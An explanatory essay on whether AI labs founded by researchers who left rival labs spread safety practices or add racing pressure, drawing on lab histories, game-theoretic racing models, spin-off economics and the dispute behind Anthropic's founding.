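# AI labs founded by departing researchers: do they spread safety practices or add competitors?

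## The labs founded by leavers and the question they raise

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models, the *frontier* of the field, and several of them began when researchers left a rival. A *breakaway lab* is a developer of advanced AI models whose founders left another such developer, its *parent lab*, to start it. The best-known case is Anthropic, which a group of OpenAI employees started in 2021. Former OpenAI executives have since founded Safe Superintelligence (2024) and Thinking Machines Lab (2025). Founders of breakaway labs have often given safety as a reason for leaving, but people disagree about whether their labs have made the industry safer. A new lab may spread safety practices to companies that would otherwise have ignored them, but it also competes with the rest of the industry for money, chips and customers.

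The number of such ventures is growing quickly. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product.

### The line of descent

The line starts with DeepMind, a London lab founded in 2010 and acquired by Google in 2014. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made its founders' emails public, and Tom's Hardware concluded from them that DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for founding OpenAI. Sam Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news".

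This correspondence led to OpenAI, a non-profit. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work for humanity as a whole without needing to earn a financial return, and reported $1 billion in pledges. It only partly fits the definition of a breakaway lab, and the later labs fit better. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google (Fortune, 2015), but its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, came from the payments company Stripe.

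| Lab | Year | Founders | Where they came from | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Google (Sutskever); others from outside the AI labs | AI that benefits humanity as a whole |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI | Reliable, interpretable and steerable AI systems |
| Mistral | 2023 | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | Google DeepMind and Meta | Open, efficient models that customers can run themselves |
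| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and a team of researchers | OpenAI's board (Musk); several labs (the team) | Understanding the universe |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy, Daniel Gross | OpenAI; Gross had worked at Apple | A safe superintelligence, and no other product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mira Murati and colleagues | Mostly OpenAI | AI that people can understand and customise |
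| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Google | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering |

Anthropic's founders included OpenAI's vice president of research, Dario Amodei, and its vice president of safety and policy, his sister Daniela. At least nine other OpenAI employees followed them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). When Anthropic announced the $124 million, it expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term" (Anthropic, 2021). Two funding rounds later, it described itself as a company founded to build AI products as well as to do research, and *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, mentioned on 19 November 2026 that it was due to list on the stock market that day. OpenAI changed more, starting as a non-profit in 2015 and filing confidentially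 for a share offering in June 2026. A lab's founding statement is therefore a poor guide to what it will be doing five years later.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has the narrowest purpose of the group, which is to build safe AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. It plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Sutskever had nearly brought Altman down in a failed boardroom revolt a few months earlier (Hetzner, 2024). Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, and at least seven of the first 29 people at her company, Thinking Machines Lab, came from OpenAI (Goldman, 2025). Its chief scientist, John Schulman, had co-founded OpenAI and then spent five months at Anthropic. The lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 with *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download, run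 and alter the model. The company does not claim that Inkling is the strongest model available (Axios, 2026).

Mistral, xAI and Discovery Loop did not make safety their main stated purpose. In *Our Seed Round*, Discovery Loop's Jeff Dean (2026) wrote of bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster". The company says it has already run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure (CNA, *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*). Breakaway labs have different aims, so an argument about Anthropic does not apply to all of them.

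### Safety practice and safety culture

Sutskever said in 2024 that by "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety (GZERO Media, *What is “safe” superintelligence?*). The comparison is apt in one respect, because the nuclear industry supplied much of the vocabulary for describing careful organisations.

A *safety practice* is something a lab observably does to limit harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. *Safety culture* is the set of shared priorities that decide what an organisation does when safety conflicts with speed or profit. The phrase dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a report on the Chernobyl accident. It caught on before anyone had defined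 it, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Other industries adopted the idea and reworded it. RSSB, the British rail safety body, lists several versions in *What is safety culture?*, including "the way we do things around here", and finds no universal definition.

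The nuclear group divided culture into the framework that managers build and the way staff respond to it. The framework includes a written safety policy, clear lines of responsibility, enough people and money, and an internal unit that checks safety work and reports to senior management. A competitor could copy most of this from documents, but not the alertness and sense of accountability that the group wanted from staff. The group warned that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". It also expected every organisation to read its description and reply "But this is what we do already", so it included a long appendix of questions for self-examination, which it did not want anyone to treat as a yes/no checklist.

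Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations, distinguished between what people in an organisation visibly do, what they say they value, and the assumptions they act on. *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes his advice to look for places where conduct and stated values disagree, then find out what drives the conduct. A lab can copy a rival's test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and, within weeks, run the same questions and report the results in the same format. Copying the test does not determine what the lab's managers will do if it shows a dangerous capability three days before a launch. Such conflicts reveal a lab's culture, but outsiders seldom see them.

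AI companies do talk about culture. When Anthropic had about 40 employees, Daniela Amodei spoke of ensuring that it had "the culture and governance" to develop safe systems as it grew. A former OpenAI safety employee has called that company's safety culture broken and wants AI firms to rely on experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. An executive's aspiration and one former employee's complaint are weak evidence. The nuclear analogy is also limited, because the advisory group put legislation at the top of its scheme, with regulators behind it, whereas AI labs have largely written their own rules.

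### Policies, model cards and racing pressure

A *frontier safety policy* sets out which dangerous abilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For each ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, the lab sets a *capability threshold*, the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the lab is supposed to apply the safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's parameters. Some policies have included a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) in September 2023, but the idea of putting conditions on release is older. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before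 the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Under a voluntary policy, the same company typically writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* now argues for standards that all labs would share, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A *model card* or *system card* is a document that a lab publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and risks. It can also report how the lab applied a rule it had set in advance in its policy to that model. OpenAI published one for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. Cards are dated, so they help readers trace influence by showing which lab first reported a given test and how long the others took to follow. But the lab chooses what to include, so if a card omits a test, the lab may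 not have run it or may have kept the result private.

*Racing pressure* is the incentive to cut safety work in order not to fall behind a rival. If two labs have models of similar strength and one wants six more weeks of testing, the other may release first and attract customers and investors who then stay. Both labs may therefore test for less time than they would like. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs were keeping to comparable standards, though a company that has just paused has an interest in emphasizing the sacrifice. Several employees at frontier companies told Axios they feared executives would choose profit over safety, according to Tom's Hardware. Safe Superintelligence advertises a business model that would leave its safety work "insulated from short-term commercial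 pressures", a selling point that makes sense only if such pressures are strong elsewhere.

### Two hypotheses about breakaway labs

According to the *carrier hypothesis*, breakaway labs spread safety practices. Their founders bring methods and convictions from the parent lab and develop them more freely. Rivals then copy the results because employees, customers or governments come to expect them. Supporters call this last step a *race to the top*. Thinking Machines Lab promised in its founding statement to share "best practices and recipes for how to build safe AI systems" with the industry.

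According to the *competitor hypothesis*, a breakaway lab is mainly one more rival. Whatever its founders intended, it has to raise money, hire scarce researchers and release models that earn enough to fund the next ones. This increases the pressure to race on every lab, including the new one.

Labs founded by departing researchers can both spread safety practices and add competitors, as events in late 2026 suggest. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models and to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026) reported. The pledge had some effect, since by 19 November Zvi was writing about OpenAI's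 "new somewhat embedded evaluators". The same article shows Anthropic's new flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as near equals on measures of ability. OpenAI thus took up a practice proposed by its breakaway lab while the two were competing for the same customers. The open question is how large each effect is, and the hypotheses lead to different expectations on four points.

| What to look at | If breakaway labs are carriers | If they are mainly competitors |
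|---|---|---|
| Who adopts what, and when | The new lab introduces a practice and rivals follow with recognisably similar ones | Rivals adopt the cheap practices; costly ones spread only under legal or public pressure |
| The new lab when safety costs it money | It delays releases or gives up revenue to keep its commitments | It loosens its commitments as rivals draw level |
| The parent lab | It matches the new lab's practices, partly to keep its staff | It loses its most careful people and becomes less careful |
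| How fast rivals release | Intervals between models hold steady or lengthen, with time for testing | Intervals and testing periods shrink |

Adoption is the easiest of these to observe, but also the easiest to misread. If two labs publish similar policies within months of each other, one may have copied the other, or the same government may have asked both for a policy.

Restraint that requires sacrifice is harder to fake. Sutskever told Bloomberg in 2024 that his company, SSI, would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence, which set it an unusually clear test. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a product might be close. If SSI sells something short of superintelligence, it will have given up a commitment that was costing it revenue. Restraint by a breakaway lab still needs to be compared with restraint elsewhere,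 because OpenAI, the parent in most of these cases, also accepted a costly pause.

Departures can have mixed effects on safety at the parent lab. OpenAI lost its vice president of safety and policy to Anthropic, and a lab that loses such people might publish better safety documents afterwards but follow them less. A parent lab and its offshoot can also share financial interests. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop, so it stands to profit if its former employees succeed.

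Release dates are public, but labs may also release faster because they have more chips and money, regardless of who their rivals are. And a lab can add to racing pressure without releasing anything. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, according to Singh, and other labs have to replace any researchers it hires from them.

### The counterfactual problem

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened otherwise, in this case if nobody had founded the breakaway lab. Medical researchers estimate it by giving a drug to one group of patients and withholding it from a similar group. Researchers can't make that kind of comparison for breakaway labs because there is only one AI industry, and nobody can observe a 2021 in which the Amodeis and their colleagues stayed at OpenAI.

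People can reach opposite verdicts from the same facts, depending on what they assume would have happened otherwise. If the group had stayed, it might have made OpenAI more cautious, in which case its departure did harm that no study of Anthropic's conduct would detect. Or it might have lost every argument inside the company. The investors who backed Anthropic might have funded another start-up with less interest in safety, or no AI company at all. Rivals might have written frontier safety policies anyway.

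Altman's original case for OpenAI rested on a guess that someone would build advanced AI whatever he did, so a better-intentioned builder could only help. If he was right, OpenAI added little danger. But if OpenAI sped up the whole field, then by acting on that guess he helped create the race he had taken for granted. Every founder who leaves to build the same technology more safely relies on some version of his reasoning.

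Comparing labs with one another only partly solves the problem. People who leave over safety differ from people who stay, so a lab full of them may look careful even if its existence changed nobody else's behaviour. The labs also influence each other. Once Anthropic publishes a policy, every competitor can read it, so no unexposed lab can serve as a control. Although there are few cases to compare, researchers can still rule out particular explanations. A rival that was already running a test before the breakaway lab existed did not learn the test there. If a lab's managers cut an evaluation short in the week of a competitor's launch, their internal messages may show why.

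## What theories of racing and of spin-off firms predict

Economists can model a simplified AI industry and see what changes when another firm enters. Other researchers have studied what happened when employees in older industries, from cars to lasers, left to compete with their employers. The models leave out much of what AI labs do, and the studies concern firms that made other products, so each helps only where its assumptions hold for breakaway labs.

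### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

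The capability range, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, capabilities differ so widely that skimping seldom changes who wins. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

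In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams are in the same position, we look for a safety level that no team would gain by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium). Suppose all *n* teams have chosen safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*, and one team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

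- The team gains the races that it would otherwise have lost narrowly, because its capability was less than ε below the best rival's. This happens with probability ε/μ. Each such race is worth *se*, since the team gets *s* on average from winning and *s*(1 − *e*) from letting the rival win. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
- In the 1/*n* of races that the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The loss is ε/*n*.

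In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*).

If μ is at least *ne*, the formula gives 1 or more and every team takes full precautions, which matches the paper's result. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, and the table lists it for μ = 1.

| Teams | Safety level when *e* = 1 | Risk when *e* = 1 | Risk when *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
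| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A third team raises the risk because it makes every team less likely to win. Each team then has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous, but a small cut in precautions still raises its chance of winning by as much as before. Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams. Two teams with an enmity of *e* = 0.5 run no risk, but if some of their staff leave on bad terms, producing three teams with *e* = 1, the risk rises to 0.67. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge, whereas founding a breakaway lab adds a team.

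### Adding a careful team

Every team in the paper has the same motives, so the model does not include a lab whose founders care more about safety than their rivals do. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, adds one. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1 as before, two ordinary teams with safety level *s* face a careful team that always sets its own level to 1. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds each rival's by more than 1 − *s*, the advantage they get from weaker precautions. This happens with probability *s*³/3.

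An ordinary team still gains as many extra wins from a small cut in safety as before, but it now wins slightly less than half the time. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = (1 − *s*³/3)/2, so *s* is about 0.48. The careful team wins about 4 per cent of races, and the risk is 0.499, almost the same as before that team entered.

The same method covers some variations. In the fourth row below, the careful team starts ahead in capability by two thirds of the whole range. In the last row it has no head start, but some outside pressure, such as a law or customer demand, has raised the other two teams to *s* = 0.60.

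| Race | Ordinary teams' safety level | Careful team's chance of winning | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Three ordinary teams | 0.33 | – | 0.67 |
| Two ordinary, one careful | 0.48 | 4% | 0.50 |
| Two ordinary, one careful with a large head start | 0.33 | 33% | 0.44 |
| Two ordinary teams raised to 0.60, one careful | 0.60 | 7% | 0.37 |

A careful entrant thus helps only if it can win or can change what the others do. With the large head start, the careful team wins a third of all races, but the ordinary teams respond to a third serious rival by cutting their precautions to 0.33, which removes much of the benefit. The risk falls more if the two ordinary teams behave moderately better, even though the careful team still nearly always loses.

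The table also shows the size of the counterfactual problem. Adding a careful team to a two-team race barely changes the risk, but if that team takes a place that a third ordinary team would otherwise have filled, the risk falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

### Rivals that watch each other

In the model, the risk is higher when teams know their capabilities. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, it rises from 0.50 to 0.67 for two teams and from 0.67 to 0.75 for three, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its precautions at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to reduce its own precautions and overtake.

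The effect of a new lab therefore depends mainly on its position in the race. One that enters far behind the top two labs leaves Δ unchanged, while one that enters just behind the leader forces the leader to take fewer precautions. By the same logic, a runner-up that would never cut corners would pose no such threat, provided the leader believed this. The leader could then take full precautions and still win.

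The teams in this model choose once, at the same time, and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that this leaves out how firms observe each other and coordinate, which is the focus of their own model. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they decide to stop, and each advance by the leader raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If they see this only after a delay, racing forever can become self-sustaining, because a firm that stops gets no timely response from its rival.

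Information therefore does harm in the 2013 model, where a team can use it only to judge how much safety to sacrifice. It helps when firms move repeatedly, because they can use it to reward restraint. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each would rather wait for the other to stop than stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), a sequel by the same economists, was prompted by Dario Amodei's call to slow the most advanced models. In its model, firms can pause and resume, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability has outrun safety. At low risk, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. If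 a firm can hide its internal models until it releases them, it can build up a larger lead before its rival notices, so pacing becomes harder to sustain. A breakaway lab that got the industry to reveal more about unreleased models would, on this account, make restraint easier even if no competitor copied its safety policy. But both papers mainly analyse two firms, and each additional lab is another that the others have to monitor.

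*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects risk. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so it might as well try to win. This reasoning is close to Altman's in 2015, and it can be sound for each firm while leaving all of them worse off.

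The same model also suggests how the carrier hypothesis could hold without imitation. If one firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. A breakaway lab seems less likely to have this effect than a government project, because it can rewrite a voluntary commitment and has to keep raising money from investors who want a return. The assumption of a fixed pool is also doubtful, since some of the money behind the new labs might otherwise have gone outside AI. In the model, more resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but they reduce the risk when there are few firms and increase it when there are many.

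An earlier model by one of the three economists, in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), leads to the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. Every firm in the model ends up with a product, and the least cautious firm determines the chance of catastrophe. Any more cautious firm can relax to that firm's level and win more of the prize without making catastrophe more likely. All firms therefore choose the same level of caution, which depends only on the firm that most wants to win. Two is the worst number of firms, at least when firms value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. With more competitors, relaxing slightly is less likely to decide the contest, so firms have less reason to do it.

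Economic theory thus does not settle whether one more lab makes the industry safer or more dangerous. Polborn's assumptions resemble today's market in one respect, since several labs sell similar products at once and any of them could cause an accident. His model is also the most pessimistic about good intentions, because in his model a lab that starts out more careful than the rest has an incentive to loosen its rules. The competitor hypothesis predicts the same for Anthropic and its successors.

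People in a laboratory version of the race responded to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps and had a higher payoff, but it carried a growing chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The experiment tested maximum setback chances of 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

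The preregistered hypotheses failed. Players took as many unsafe steps when the maximum was 60 per cent as when it was 90, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the opponent's previous move did predict unsafe choices. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafely (converted from the coefficient in the fullest regression). Players also tended to choose unsafely when they were behind, though this result was less robust.

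A safe opponent, in turn, made players more likely to switch to safe play, as the carrier hypothesis would predict. This evidence is weak because the researchers looked for the pattern only after their planned tests had failed. The players also risked a setback only to themselves, whereas an AI disaster would harm people outside the race.

### What the racing model leaves out

The 2013 model omits imitation, regulation and customers who will pay for safety, which are the main ways a breakaway lab could do good.

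In the model, a team always gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. Suppose instead that a new lab invents precautions that slow development less, such as an automated test that replaces weeks of manual work, and its rivals copy them. If each unit of safety now reduces speed by only *k* units, the equilibrium becomes *s* = μ/(*kne*), by the same derivation as before. A third team that halves *k* for everyone brings the risk down to 0.33, compared with 0.50 for two teams using the old methods. To cancel out the danger it adds merely by competing, the third team has to cut *k* by a third across the industry. This is a demanding condition, and a lab does not meet it by only publishing a longer list of precautions that each slow development as much as before.

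If a regulator could enforce a legal minimum of *s* = 0.60, teams that wanted to go lower would all choose 0.60, and the risk would be 0.40 however many of them there were. A breakaway lab might therefore do more for safety by supporting a law than by setting an example, provided that the regulator can measure what the law requires. UChicago Harris also reports that Bueno de Mesquita sees selfish reasons why firms may support rules, because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. A lab's support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that it is unusually concerned about safety.

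Customers could reward safety by paying more for it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that labs may have some profit motive to make AI safe if the market or the fear of costly regulation demands it, but warns that fierce competition can distort this calculation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds safety to an ordinary model of competition. Companies that use a language model choose how much to invest in safety before they compete for sales, and the language model's provider makes its own investment. A bank has good reason to pay for a chatbot that does not leak account details, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same chatbot could help someone make a weapon, since strangers would bear most of that harm. Market pressure is therefore more likely to spread practices that protect the buyer than practices that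 protect other people.

The model also treats disaster as a single event. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that all firms get a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which implies that it affects them equally. Smaller accidents can hurt one lab and teach the others something. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can then lead firms to release too early, to gain the advantage of being first, or too late, to learn from their rivals' experiments. A breakaway lab that releases a model first may give everyone else useful information about what goes wrong, while its own customers suffer the harm.

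### Why employees leave to compete

The racing models take the number of firms as given, while economists who study spin-offs ask where the firms come from. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) reviews research on companies whose founders left an established firm in the same industry. In many innovative industries, such companies make up a fifth or more of entrants, and they consistently do better than other start-ups. The most successful firms produce the most spin-offs, and usually the best ones. Departures become more common when a firm gets a new chief executive, particularly one from outside.

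Klepper and Thompson found that many of the leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers began with a disagreement. Two senior employees proposed a four-cylinder car to the car maker Olds, and left in 1906 after its owners withdrew their support at the last minute. A manager at the laser company Spectra-Physics saw more promise in a miniature laser than his employer did, and co-founded Uniphase, whose work led to hand-held scanners.

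The semiconductor firm Fairchild began when eight top employees left their employer over a disagreement. It produced 24 spin-offs, including Intel and AMD, and stopped being an independent chip maker in 1987. The sequence from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic looks similar. In Silicon Valley, too, people who left over a disagreement usually created a direct competitor, even when the disagreement was sincere.

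In Klepper and Thompson's model, managers estimate the best strategy, θ, from imperfect evidence. A firm that follows strategy *x* is worth *A* − (θ − *x*)², where *A* is its value if its strategy is exactly right. A manager whose estimate of θ differs from *x* by Δ believes the firm is losing Δ² in value, and leaves once Δ² is at least *k*, the cost of starting a new firm. (Δ and *k* have different meanings in the racing model.) In this model, the managers who leave are better informed than their colleagues, but their colleagues cannot recognise this. Other economists have explained similar departures by overconfidence, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which explanation applies.

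The condition Δ² ≥ *k* suggests that a smaller disagreement is enough to make someone leave when investors are eager to fund new labs. Investors put far more into Safe Superintelligence at its start than into Anthropic in 2021. A founder who cites safety today therefore gives weaker evidence of a serious dispute than one who did so when money was scarce, although the computing power that a competitive lab needs has also become far more expensive.

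Some founders leave to carry on with old ideas that their employers are abandoning. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, observe that history has many examples of such spin-offs. Safe Superintelligence fits this description fairly well, since its plan to do research without selling products resembles OpenAI's in 2015.

When a car or chip spin-off began with a disagreement over the product, customers could judge which side was right. They could, for example, drive a four-cylinder car and compare it with the older model. But if founders left an AI lab because they thought its testing inadequate, customers can't easily see whether the new lab tests better, and a model that nobody tested properly may work well for years. Commercial success would show that the founders can build good models, but not that they were right about safety.

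### What leavers take with them

Founders take knowledge as well as opinions from their old firms. According to Klepper and Thompson, a 2004 study of the disk drive industry by Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues found that firms with better technology had spin-offs with better technology, and that firms with better technology survived longer. Another study of the same industry did not find that spin-offs from technically stronger parents lasted longer, so spin-offs may inherit better technology without being guaranteed to succeed.

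For AI labs, this finding supports both hypotheses. A researcher who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities probably also knows a lot about training a powerful one, and takes both kinds of knowledge to the new lab. Investors pay for the technical part of that knowledge. A lab founded by people leaving a top company should therefore become a strong competitor sooner than an ordinary start-up, whatever happens to its safety practices.

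In two studies of Silicon Valley law firms, Damon Phillips examined what happens when lawyers leave to found new firms. The first, published in 2002 and covering 1946 to 1996, found that when founders took resources and routines with them, the new firm's chances of survival improved and the parent's declined. The second, from 2005, found that founders were more likely to promote women to leading positions if women had long held such positions at their previous firms, and less likely if those firms had kept women in subordinate roles.

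The 2002 result applies poorly to AI labs. A law firm's main assets are its lawyers and their clients, so departing partners can take much of the business with them. An AI lab also owns chips, data and trained models, which stay behind when researchers leave. OpenAI kept growing after the group that founded Anthropic left. The 2002 result is also about survival rather than safety, and a parent lab could do well commercially while becoming less careful.

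The employment study is more relevant to safety culture, because promotion also depends on habits and expectations that no contract fully describes. Phillips found that founders reproduced these, both good and bad. If the same holds for AI labs, people who leave because they dislike their employer's priorities will bring some of those priorities with them, such as the expectation that a launch date is fixed and testing has to fit around it. However, Phillips's founders had not generally left to change how law firms treated women. A group that leaves specifically over safety may think harder about which routines to keep.

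### Why firms in one field grow alike

Even if a new lab introduces better practices, other labs still have to adopt them. In their 1983 article *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become similar through coercive pressure from governments and from organisations they depend on, imitation of apparently successful organisations when nobody is sure what works, and professional norms that people learn in training and carry from job to job. Organisations may adopt a practice because it makes them look legitimate, whether or not it makes them work better.

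All of these pressures could produce similar frontier safety policies, but they would leave different traces.

| Source of similarity | What it would look like among AI labs | What it would say about the breakaway lab |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Labs publish policies close to a government deadline, covering what the government asked for | It deserves little credit, unless it helped to shape the request |
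| Imitation | Rivals publish later and reuse its structure or distinctive terms | It supplied the model |
| Professional norms | Practices appear after particular people change jobs, or after specialists agree on a method | It matters as one employer among several |

DiMaggio and Powell expected imitation to be strongest in fields with much uncertainty and few agreed measures of success, which fits AI safety well. But they wrote about fields that had settled over decades. The leading AI labs have existed for a few years and still differ on basic matters such as whether to release open weights.

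### When labs can cooperate on safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that labs are more likely to cooperate rather than race if they expect others to cooperate and if everyone gains a lot from it. They argued that cooperation is also more likely if a lab loses little by cooperating alone, gains little by not cooperating when others do, and would suffer along with the rest if nobody cooperated. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later joined Anthropic.

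A breakaway lab affects several of these conditions, in different directions. Its founders know their former colleagues, which may make an informal agreement easier or, after a bitter split, much harder. If the labs sell similar models to the same customers, each gains more by breaking the agreement, since buyers can switch to whichever lab releases first. And when a third lab joins two others, each has to trust two competitors instead of one, and a single defection can ruin the agreement.

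A lab can probably do more about trust than about any of the other conditions. Amodei said in January 2026 that he would prefer a slower pace if competitors slowed down too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). Embedded evaluators could help by confirming that a lab has stopped training when it says it has. They would have to report quickly, and to rival labs as well as their host, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a pause does not slow competitors down if they learn about it too late.

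## What the founders and their critics say

Anthropic, like many of the spin-offs that Klepper and Thompson studied, began with a disagreement between senior employees and their employer. The people involved have described the quarrel in memos, interviews and court testimony, and they differ on how much of it was about safety.

### Why the Amodeis left OpenAI

Dario Amodei wrote a long memo during his last weeks at OpenAI in late 2020, which Hagey outlines in *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026. Amodei distinguished "market companies" such as OpenAI, which hoped to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including artificial general intelligence (AGI), from a "public-good company", which would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good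 and 25 per cent market. He wrote this before Anthropic had a brand to protect, so it is better evidence of his motives than the company's later publicity, though he was already gathering colleagues for a new venture and had reason to make it sound attractive.

Hagey, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, also describes years of conflict over power and credit. In 2017 Musk had Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever list what each employee had contributed, and 10 to 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. Brockman also suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei felt that selling it to Russia or China would be close to treason, and he thought about quitting. In 2018 he agreed to stay if Altman ensured that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge,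 then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire Altman if he did a bad job.

The worst arguments were about Brockman's role in the GPT language models. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off the project, and Daniela Amodei, who co-led it, offered to step down rather than let him join. Dario was also angry to be left out when Brockman and Altman were due to meet Barack Obama. When Dario was promoted in 2019, he was promised the same publicity as the co-founders. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and the siblings denied it. When Altman asked Dario to stay at the end of that year, Dario demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

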